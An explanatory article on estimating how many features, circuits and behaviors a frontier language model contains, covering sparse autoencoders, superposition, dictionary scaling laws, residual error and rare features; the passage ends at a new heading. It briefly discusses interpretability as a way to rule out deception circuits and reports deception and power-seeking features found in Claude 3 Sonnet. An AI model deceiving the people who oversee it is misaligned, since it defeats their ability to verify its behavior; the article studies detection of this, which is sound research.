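# Estimating how many distinct behaviors and mechanisms a frontier model contains

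## What is being counted, and why the total matters

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), using billions of numerical weights adjusted during training on a vast body of writing. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand, so nobody knows in advance what rules it will learn. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify these rules by studying what the parts of trained networks do. They tend to report lists of concepts they have located and computations they have traced. Calculating what share of a model such a list covers requires knowing how long the complete list would be, and there is no agreed figure for frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

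The practical stake is a piece of arithmetic:

$$\text{work remaining} = (\text{items in the model} - \text{items explained}) \times \text{cost per item}$$

The largest dictionary of features in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) has roughly 12 million working entries, extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic. A feature is one thing that the model represents internally, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in computer code. If a person needed five minutes to examine each feature, 12 million would take a million hours, or 500 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that there may be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model". At the same rate, a billion features would take about 42,000 person-years.

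Five minutes is only an assumption, and the true figure could be much lower. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), researchers paid online workers to describe units of image networks in one sentence each, which took about 30 seconds per description. At that speed, the two jobs would take 50 and about 4,200 person-years. Language models can also do the work. In the pipeline of *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), one language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes an interpretation, and a language model then uses that interpretation to predict which other passages will activate the feature. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) puts the price of writing one such description at about 0.02 cents with a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and about 0.3 cents with the larger GPT-4o. If those prices held elsewhere, describing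 twelve million features would cost between 2,400 and 36,000 dollars, and describing a billion would cost between 200,000 and 3 million. These prices are for features of GPT-2, a small and old model, and leave out the cost of checking the descriptions. Automation can cut the cost per item by orders of magnitude, but it doesn't change the number of items, so the larger job is still 83 times the smaller one.

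### Inside a language model

When a model processes a text, its parts take on numerical values called activations. These change with each text, while the model's weights stay fixed after training. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which carry a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back, so the stream is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream passes information between layers but does no processing itself.

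A typical layer has two parts. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token separately. The units in the middle of the MLP are the model's neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the stream, passes the result through a nonlinear function and outputs a single value. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and one MLP usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, by halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1.

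The coordinates of the stream are arbitrary, so counting its dimensions is not enough. If the whole space were rotated, and every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it were rotated to match, the coordinates would be completely different but the model's outputs would be identical. Neurons are better units to count because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so their axes are not arbitrary. Neurons are easy to count, but the value of the count depends on whether each neuron has one function. Researchers have repeatedly found neurons in language models that respond to several apparently unrelated things, which are called polysemantic neurons.

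### Features and superposition

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed a different unit. They took features to be the fundamental units of neural networks and held that a feature corresponds to a direction, that is, a particular weighted combination of neurons in a layer. A single neuron is then a special case. The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this: if features 1, 2, 3 and so on are present with strengths $a_1, a_2, a_3$, the activation vector is the sum

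$$a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + a_3 w_3 + \dots$$

where each $w_i$ is the direction for one feature. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". Only this last step is linear. Working out whether a passage alludes to the Golden Gate Bridge may take a good deal of nonlinear computation.

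"Feature" has never had a settled definition, which is awkward for anyone hoping to count features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions and declined to commit to any of them. In the broad sense a feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the model represents internally. Many papers also use the word for the entries that an extraction method produces, though an entry may or may not match anything in the model. The word "latent" keeps the two apart: a latent is an entry in the extracted dictionary. (Usage is loose here too. An answer in the forum thread *What is a circuit?* applies "latent" to the model's own internal representation and "feature" to the property it stands for.)

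The second hypothesis, superposition, is why the total is so hard to determine. It holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number that fit grows exponentially with $n$ if slight overlap is allowed.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated artificial features, squeezed them through a narrow layer and trained the network to recover them:

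$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Here $x$ holds the feature values, $h$ is the compressed version, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features, on perpendicular axes, when all five were active all the time. When the features were rarely active, it represented more than two, so they could not all be perpendicular. This causes interference, because activating one feature looks like faintly activating its neighbours. However, rare features seldom occur together, and the ReLU filters out much of the noise. The same network without the ReLU never showed superposition.

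In these toy networks, the experimenters can count the represented features by checking which columns of $W$ have a length well above zero, because they defined the features themselves. For a real language model, nobody has a list of features to check, and if superposition holds, the number of dimensions gives no useful upper bound on the number of features.

Researchers now disagree about whether superposition is the right account of large models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the classic examples of superposition were misreadings and that most neurons in modern language models have one main function. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) support this with experiments on a large open model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. If they are right, counting can start from the neurons, though that approach has its own problems.

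### The proposal to list every feature

The wish for a complete list of features began as a safety concern in the 2022 toy-model paper. Elhage, Hume and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. No finite set of tests can show this. The claim covers everything in the model, so they asked for a "universal quantifier" (the logician's "for all") over features, the basic units of the network's computation. With a complete list, researchers could begin to say that circuits of a certain type do not exist. They might also find dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

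A model that understands the world has to represent unpleasant things, including deception, so the simplest claim, that it has no deception feature, is unlikely to be true and is not quite what anyone wants. The more useful claim would be that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. That is easier for a model to satisfy but harder for researchers to establish, because they need to know how features connect as well as what the features are.

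The same paper defines a "solution to superposition" as any method that can list all of a model's features. In a network without superposition, the features would coincide with neurons, so one could list them by going through the neurons one by one. The paper describes three routes: build models without superposition, recover the feature directions from an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. Most counting since then has followed the second route, using a tool called the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

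An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. In slightly simplified notation, for an activation vector $x$ and a dictionary of $F$ latents, it computes

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

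The encoder compares $x$ with a learned pattern $e_i$ for each latent and, after an offset $c_i$, gives an activation $f_i(x)$ that is zero or positive. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant vector $b$. Training adjusts all of these to minimize the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\right]$$

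averaged over many activation vectors. The first term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The second grows with the total activity of the latents, so that training pushes most of them to zero on any given token, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer active latents. The length $\lVert d_i\rVert$ closes a loophole: without it, training could shrink every activation, lengthen every direction to compensate, and reduce the penalty without making anything sparser. In the finished SAEs fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

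Researchers choose the dictionary size $F$ before training. It is typically far larger than the number of dimensions in $x$, as *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) notes, but no term in the loss measures how many features the model really has. An SAE with a million entries will yield a million latents, minus the dead ones, which never activate on a large sample of text. The number of dead latents also depends on the sample. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that 15% never activated over ten million tokens of text cut into short passages, but only 5% never activated when the passages were as long as those used to train the SAE.

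Some of the laboratories that pursued the complete list have since moved away from it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions would be more directly useful. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks and now favours work likely to help safety within 18 months. Some researchers doubt that a complete list can exist. Still, any claim that some percentage of a model has been explained depends on a total, even if the total is not stated.

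### Three totals

Features are only one of the things people mean when they ask how much a model contains. Amodei's essay describes how a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature through a circuit for "located within", and another circuit leads from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin".

One can count the things a model represents, such as Dallas, Texas, capital and Austin. One can also count its computations by counting circuits, which are sets of connected features or components that each carry out one computation. A mechanism is a circuit together with an explanation of how it carries out its computation. Producing that explanation is much of the work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into decomposing the network, describing what each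 component does, and validating the descriptions. One can also count behaviors, which are regularities in what the model outputs over some class of inputs, without looking inside the model. Naming the right state capital when given a city in the state could be one behavior or fifty, depending on who is counting.

An SAE gives evidence about how many things a model represents at one point in the network. To follow a computation, researchers need a different tool. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to predict the MLPs' outputs to the residual stream from their inputs. Because a transcoder replaces a step of the computation, researchers can trace how one feature's activity contributes to another's.

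The totals can differ enormously. Amodei guesses at a billion or more concepts but expects "millions" of circuits. One count can also grow without another. A model that learns about one more small town in Texas presumably gains a feature or two, but it gains no new computation if its existing "located within" circuit handles the town. A feature doesn't imply the matching behavior. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet and warned against reading much into their existence, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A percentage is meaningless if its numerator comes from one of these counts and its denominator from another.

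### Coverage by item and by use

Even with the right total, "how much has been explained" can mean two things. Coverage by item is the number of items found divided by the number there are. Coverage weighted by use gives each item a weight $w_i$, such as how often it is active or how much it affects the output, and divides the weight of the found items by the weight of all of them:

$$C_{\text{item}} = \frac{\text{items found}}{\text{items in total}}, \qquad C_{\text{use}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{found}} w_i}{\sum_{\text{all}} w_i}$$

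Suppose a model has 1,000 features, and the 100 most common account for 90% of all activity. A researcher who finds only those 100 has 10% coverage by item and 90% coverage by use.

Such gaps occur in practice. Ameisen and colleagues draw graphs of the features that contribute to a model's output on a single prompt, then prune them for readability. Their default settings cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten but reduce the share of behavior explained by only 20%. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, choosing them again on each pass through the network, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. A neuron that is nearly silent on one passage may matter a great deal on the next, so this result does not mean that 92% of the neurons are dispensable.

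A good score on a use-weighted measure is therefore weak evidence of how many items are missing. The 65% of variance that Templeton and colleagues report is not 65% of the features. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a running forum thread, Bushnaq (2024) argued that an SAE that captured only half of a model's features, or a tenth, might raise prediction error by just a small fraction of a unit. The same damage looks severe when expressed in training compute. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model usually degraded its predictions to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

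The weights also depend on whose use we measure. testingthewaters (2026) replied to the two Goodfire essays in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asking which texts the results came from and to see the methods tried on gibberish, rare tokens that set off strange outputs, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Ordinary text contains almost none of these, so whatever responds to them gets a weight close to zero.

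That may be acceptable for predicting what a model will do on a normal day, but not for the purpose Elhage, Hume and colleagues had in mind, because a single missing circuit is enough to make "no such circuit exists" false. Their purpose calls for measuring coverage by item, and even a high percentage leaves many items unexamined if the total is large. In a model with a billion features, 99% coverage leaves out ten million.

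## How many features larger dictionaries extract

The most direct way to estimate how many features a model has is to train larger and larger dictionaries until no new features appear. Between 2023 and 2024, the largest dictionaries grew from about 131,000 entries to more than 33 million, and the researchers who trained the 33-million-entry dictionary believed it was far from complete.

### From one layer to whole model families

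Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer, which they regarded as roughly the simplest language model that nobody understood. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation samples from its 512 MLP neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 entries, one per neuron, to 131,072, or 256 per neuron. Most of their close analysis used a dictionary of 4,096 entries.

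In 2024, researchers began applying the method to commercial models. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs at the midpoint of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million entries, trained on the residual stream of GPT-4 five-sixths of the way through the network. The researchers expected many features at that point, but not yet a narrow focus on the next token. Much stronger models have since replaced both Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

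The open suites of 2025 and 2026 have smaller dictionaries but many more of them. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs and transcoders on every layer and sub-layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's documentation for one of these models, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists dictionary sizes of 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million, and the developers generally recommend the middle two. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers each layer of models in Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives *Qwen-Scope*'s dictionary sizes as 32,000 to 80,000 and presents its own suite for the versions of Qwen3 trained to follow instructions.

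| Model | Year of the SAEs | Site | Entries per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 2023 | MLP neurons | 512 to 131,072 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2024 | Residual stream, halfway through | 1, 4 and 34 million |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | Residual stream, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million |
| Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | 2025 | Every layer and sub-layer | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 2026 | Residual stream, every layer | 32,000 to 80,000 |
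| Qwen3, instruction-following | 2026 | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 16,000 and 65,000 |

A suite can still contain millions of latents in total. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, has 28 layers, and He and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in each. At 65,000 latents each, the 84 SAEs hold about 5.5 million. That sum overcounts features because the residual stream carries information forward. A feature written at layer 5 is still there at layer 6 unless something removes it, so the SAEs for both layers can find it and the sum counts it twice. Using only one layer undercounts features, because it misses those the model computes later or has already discarded.

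### Entries and live latents

A dictionary's size is a poor count of its features because some entries are dead. In the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, from smallest to largest, about 2%, 35% and 65% of entries were dead, leaving roughly 1.03 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million live ones. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many entries as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones.

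The number of dead latents depends heavily on how one trains the SAE, so the growing share of dead entries is unlikely to mean that Sonnet was running out of features. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die if they did nothing to prevent it, and that two changes to training kept most of them alive. They started each latent with its encoder pattern parallel to its decoder direction, and they added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss, which can revive them. With these changes, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their GPT-4 dictionary were dead, which leaves about 15 million. That dictionary was half the size of the largest Sonnet dictionary but had more live latents. This doesn't show that GPT-4 had more features, because the models, layers and training methods all differed.

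The definition of "dead" matters too. Both groups called a latent dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens. If a latent activates on a fraction $p$ of tokens, independently each time, the probability that it stays silent throughout is

$$(1-p)^{10^7} \approx e^{-10^7 p}$$

A good latent for something very rare would usually count as dead. A latent that activates once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of being counted this way.

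The count of live latents can also be too high, because a latent can be alive without representing a distinct feature. Gao and colleagues reported that many of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear meaning. Some live latents may also be fragments of one broader feature. Since the live count can be too high or too low, it gives neither a firm minimum nor a firm maximum for the number of features in the layer.

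The other statistics for Sonnet don't resolve the question either. Fewer than 300 latents were active per token, so the average live latent in the largest dictionary was active on fewer than one token in 39,000. The dictionary with 1 million live latents and the one with 12 million both explained at least 65% of the variance, so that minimum doesn't distinguish them.

### Scaling laws for reconstruction error

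If the number of latents can't reveal the total, perhaps the reconstruction error can. Gao and colleagues measured how it falls as dictionaries grow. Their SAEs use a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ most active latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents exactly, so the researchers could change the dictionary size $n$ while holding $k$ constant. They scaled the error so that 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 means doing no better than guessing the average activation every time. For SAEs on GPT-4, trained until the error stopped improving, they fitted

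$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}$$

This is simpler than it looks. Once $k$ is fixed, the first term is a power of $n$ and the second is a constant. With 32 active latents, the formula becomes approximately

$$L(n) = 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.199$$

As the dictionary grows, the first term shrinks and the second, irreducible term stays constant. The formula gives an error of about 0.36 for a million latents, 0.30 for 16 million and 0.25 for a billion. The last two figures are extrapolations, since the team lacked the compute to train its 16-million-latent SAE to convergence. Halving the first term takes about 71 times as many latents.

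Suppose that a layer contained exactly $N$ features and an SAE could learn all of them. The error should then stop falling abruptly once the dictionary reached $N$ entries. Under a power law, the reducible error instead keeps falling by the same proportion each time the dictionary grows tenfold, whether from 10,000 to 100,000 entries or from 100 million to a billion. The fitted curve therefore predicts how much a larger dictionary will help but does not give an estimate of $N$. The error might still level off at some dictionary size larger than anyone has tried.

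A falling error also doesn't prove that a larger dictionary is finding new features. Picking one entry from a million conveys about 20 bits of information, and picking one from a billion conveys about 30. With the same number of active latents, the larger dictionary can therefore describe an activation more precisely even if there is nothing new to discover. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise, which has no features, and the error still fell as the dictionary grew. It fell much more slowly than on activations from GPT-2 small, which also have 768 dimensions, with an exponent of about -0.04 for the noise and -0.26 for GPT-2. The steeper slope suggests that the SAEs were finding real structure in GPT-2, but some improvement would have happened anyway. An infinitely large dictionary could have an entry for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly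 with a single latent, without explaining any of them.

The irreducible term is puzzling because if a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything, the error should eventually reach zero. Gao and colleagues at first expected no such term, but added one because it made the fit much better. They suspect that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the error on the least structured ones falls so slowly that it looks constant. The term is best understood as a description of the curve over the sizes tested. It also depends on the number of active latents, which researchers choose. Raising that number from 32 to 128 lowers the constant from 0.199 to 0.177, and halving the error above the constant then takes a dictionary 23 times as large instead of 71 times.

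Larger dictionaries don't always help. When He and colleagues inserted their attention-output SAEs into Qwen3-1.7B, with the same number of active latents, the 65,000-entry dictionaries preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers than the 16,000-entry ones. They suspect that the larger dictionaries split stable features into less consistent pieces.

Gao and colleagues found that, in a series of models built like GPT-4, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as their dictionaries grew. This fits the idea that larger models contain more features, but it doesn't establish how many features any of the models contains.

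### The error that remains

When Gao and colleagues substituted their 16-million-latent reconstruction into GPT-4, the leftover error made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the damage with that from setting the whole residual stream to zero. Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

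The missing variance would point to a larger total if it consisted entirely of undiscovered features. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested what else it might contain, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a matrix that predicts an SAE's error, $x - \hat{x}$, from the activation vector $x$. They call the part that the matrix can predict the linear error, and the rest the nonlinear error. They fitted the matrix on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000, where it accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE.

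The reason for the split is as follows. Suppose the SAE has no latent for some feature, and the feature's direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions the SAE does know. A matrix can pick that direction out of $x$ and restore it, so missing features should show up in the linear error. But an SAE also makes mistakes about the features it has learned, for instance by misjudging how strongly they are present. Those mistakes come from a nonlinear calculation, and a matrix generally can't reproduce them. The researchers write the whole error as a sum of three parts:

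$$x - \hat{x} = \text{Dense}(x) + \text{Introduced}(x) + \sum_{i \ge m} w_i y_i$$

The final sum is over the features that a dictionary of $m$ latents has not learned, each with a strength $w_i$ and a direction $y_i$. $\text{Introduced}(x)$ is the error that the SAE itself adds. $\text{Dense}(x)$ is anything in the activation that a few active directions cannot represent, such as noise or nonlinear features.

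At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active per token, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance for a dictionary of $W$ entries as $0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$. The nonlinear error stayed near 0.122 at every size from 16,000 entries to a million. Subtracting it from the constant leaves 0.064 of linear error that growth would not remove, and only the power-law term, which they attribute to absent features, shrinks. These fits give the following split:

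| Part of the variance left unexplained | 16,000 entries | 1 million entries | 1 billion entries (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent features | 12.5% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Remaining linear error | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Nonlinear error | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Total | 31.1% | 21.9% | 19.0% |

Only the first row is direct evidence that there are more features to find. A huge number of rare features can account for a small share of the variance, so the 3.3% does not show that a million-entry dictionary has nearly all of them. Suppose a feature accounts for 1% of the variance on the tokens where it is active, and is active on one token in a billion. A billion such features would together account for only 1% of the total variance.

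The remaining linear error is probably mostly the dense component. Extra sparse latents would not capture it efficiently, however many were added, so it doesn't add a definite number to the count of latents, although it may contain things the model uses. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a separate channel for it, with a modest number of directions that can all be active at once.

The nonlinear error, the largest part at a million entries, probably comes mostly from the SAE itself. If so, counting it as undiscovered features would inflate the total. To test this, the researchers trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences support the idea, but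 they are small. Both kinds of error also harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part still matters for explaining what the model does.

The split has weaknesses. Engels and colleagues tested it on artificial data with a known answer. To make the data, they treated an SAE's output as a real activation, hid some latents and added noise. Their estimates tracked the added noise closely, with correlations of 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the introduced part, but the same test failed when they built the data from random directions. As dictionaries grew, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant only in the middle layers they studied, and it fell somewhat in other layers.

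Another experiment by Engels and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the method. They kept the model and dictionaries fixed but replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that searches for the best combination of latents for each activation. The constant in the fit fell from 0.186 to 0.136, while the nonlinear error fell only from 0.122 to 0.117. Under the new fit, absent features make up 5.4% of the variance at a million dictionary entries, instead of 3.3%.

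### What a larger dictionary costs

Compute is the practical limit on this approach. The amount needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues used scaling laws to decide how many steps to give their 34-million-entry dictionary within a fixed compute budget. They had no estimate of the total number of features, but thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding them all, even at the one layer they studied. They expected that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had, which they considered untenable without far more efficient methods.

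The open suites give an idea of the compute and storage that smaller dictionaries need. Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much compute on the first Gemma Scope as on training Gemma 2 9B, and stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations. For the second, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. The five Gemma 3 models it covers have about 44 billion parameters in total, so the tools have more than 20 times as many parameters as the models.

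A billion-entry dictionary would be another matter. Assume a residual stream with 8,192 dimensions. Each latent needs 8,192 weights in the encoder and 8,192 in the decoder, so the total is

$$2 \times 8{,}192 \times 10^9 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{13}$$

or about 16 trillion weights for one site in the model. At two bytes per weight, they would fill 33 terabytes.

Training compute also depends on how many tokens the SAE is trained on. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their 16 million latents. They found that the number of tokens needed for convergence on GPT-4 grew as about $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, but noted that this can't continue indefinitely because each latent would eventually receive almost no training signal. If every feature instead has to appear a fixed number of times before the SAE can learn it, the number of tokens grows in proportion to $n$. Starting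 from 40 billion, the first rule gives about 590 billion tokens for a billion latents and the second gives 2.5 trillion. Both figures are probably low, since the SAE with 16 million latents had not converged.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. In an SAE with efficient code, most of the computation goes to comparing each activation with every encoder pattern, which takes about 16 trillion operations per token for a billion latents. On these assumptions, training one dictionary at one layer would take between 1.5 and 6.5 times as much computation as training the model, and training a dictionary for each of the 80 layers would take between 120 and 520 times as much.

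Templeton et al. and Gao et al. both proposed mixture-of-experts SAEs, which would reduce compute by comparing each activation with only part of the dictionary. In this example, even with a hundredfold reduction, the full set would still require more compute than the model.

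## Rare features and the long tail

The case for a total in the billions starts from things a model knows but for which nobody has found a latent. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs and name tens of individual streets in many of them. Yet in their largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, they could find latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. London has 32 boroughs, so they found none for about 13. Ordinary text mentions a London borough far more often than it mentions most of the streets, people and companies that a large model knows about.

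### How common a concept has to be

Templeton and colleagues went on to test what decides whether a concept has its own latent. They chose between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). Each concept was a single word with few other common meanings, and the words varied widely in how often they occur in text. The test had three steps:

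1. The researchers gave Sonnet a short prompt ending with the concept (their example is "The physicist Richard Feynman") and recorded which latents were active on the last token.
2. They took the five most active latents and had Sonnet write an explanation of what each one responds to.
3. A person read the five explanations and judged whether any of them specifically named the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing that the latent responds to.

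The judge had to be fairly strict. A latent would not count as a Feynman latent if its explanation mentioned mid-20th-century physicists such as Richard Feynman, but it would just about count if the explanation mentioned mid-20th-century physicists, especially Richard Feynman.

The researchers then compared the results with how often each word occurred in text resembling the SAEs' training data. Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a latent, and those that it mentioned rarely or never did not. The frequency a concept needed was similar in all four categories and lower in the larger dictionaries. In each dictionary, a concept became more likely than not to have its own latent at a frequency slightly below

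$$p \approx \frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

That is about once per million tokens for the smallest dictionary and once per 12 million for the largest. When the researchers multiplied each frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. They inferred that it would take on the order of a billion live latents to find one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

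They tentatively suggest that the pattern may come from Zipf's law, which describes word frequencies fairly well. Under this law, the $n$th most common item is $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary with $n$ live latents represents the $n$ most common features, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to $1/n$, so the threshold falls as the dictionary grows. This would explain why the threshold falls at that rate, but not why it is so close to one over the number of live latents.

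A billion live latents is about 85 times as many as the largest dictionary has, so the extrapolation is long. The concepts are also all things with simple names, and the result may not hold for points of grammar, steps in reasoning or styles of writing. In addition, the word search counted every "lead" as the metal, and a concept's latent would have been missed if it was only the sixth most active.

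Larger dictionaries can also do better on such tests by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents from image models to labeled concepts, and scores rose with dictionary size even for untrained SAEs. Chance matches are less likely in the Sonnet experiment, where a written explanation had to name the concept.

### Rare in whose training data?

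A missing latent has at least two possible explanations. Sonnet may never have formed a feature for the concept, or it may have formed one that appeared too rarely in the SAE's training text for the SAE to learn it. The Sonnet experiment can't distinguish between these because the SAEs' training text closely resembled Sonnet's own, so a word that was rare in one was also rare in the other.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, varied the SAE's training text while keeping the language model fixed. They took an SAE with 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma-2b and trained one copy further on general web text, and another on 13.9 million tokens of passages from the same web text that resembled physics papers. They then grouped words from physics papers by frequency and checked what proportion of each group appeared among the ten words that some latent promoted most strongly.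 The copy trained on physics covered a much higher proportion of the rare words, many of them physics terms. A latent that promotes a word does not necessarily represent the corresponding concept, so this is weaker evidence than finding a latent for the concept itself. Still, since both copies had the same size and underlying model, the threshold must depend at least partly on the SAE's training text.

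If so, researchers could find some rare features without a very large dictionary. Suppose a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of ordinary text but once in a million tokens of a specialized collection. By the rule above, an SAE trained on that collection would need about a million live latents to find it, instead of about a billion. This helps researchers who already know what to look for, such as signs of deception. To list every feature, they would still have to identify every subject and have a collection for each.

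### San Francisco's coffee shops

Chris Olah, one of the Sonnet researchers, used gaps of this kind to make a rough estimate in a note on the "dark matter" of neural networks, part of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The largest Sonnet dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and which streets intersect. Olah estimated that each neighborhood had at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. This suggested that the model had at least a hundred times more features than the dictionary, each correspondingly rarer. With 12 million features in the dictionary, that would be at least 1.2 billion.

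Olah thought the true number was probably even higher. For instance, Claude knew who Olah was, but the researchers were far from finding an Olah feature. There might also be many features that are each used to recall one memorized piece of text. Such rare features could make up the vast majority of all features while mattering less than the common ones. Features below a certain frequency may be impossible to detect without a far more efficient method.

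The note is explicitly informal, and the estimate applies a ratio from one city's geography to the whole dictionary. Places contain many smaller places, but it's less obvious that a punctuation rule has a hundred rarer rules beneath it. If only a tenth of the latents belonged to subjects with a hundred times more detail, the total would be about 11 times the dictionary's size, or 130 million.

The estimate also assumes that each thing the model knows has its own feature. Templeton and colleagues warned that a model may specify a rare thing by combining common features. In their example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. Twenty independent yes-or-no features can distinguish more than a million things. The missing boroughs may therefore already be in the activations, as combinations of latents the dictionary has. Because a model may know a fact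 without having a feature for it, counting what the model knows does not give the number of its features.

### Skills learned in order of use

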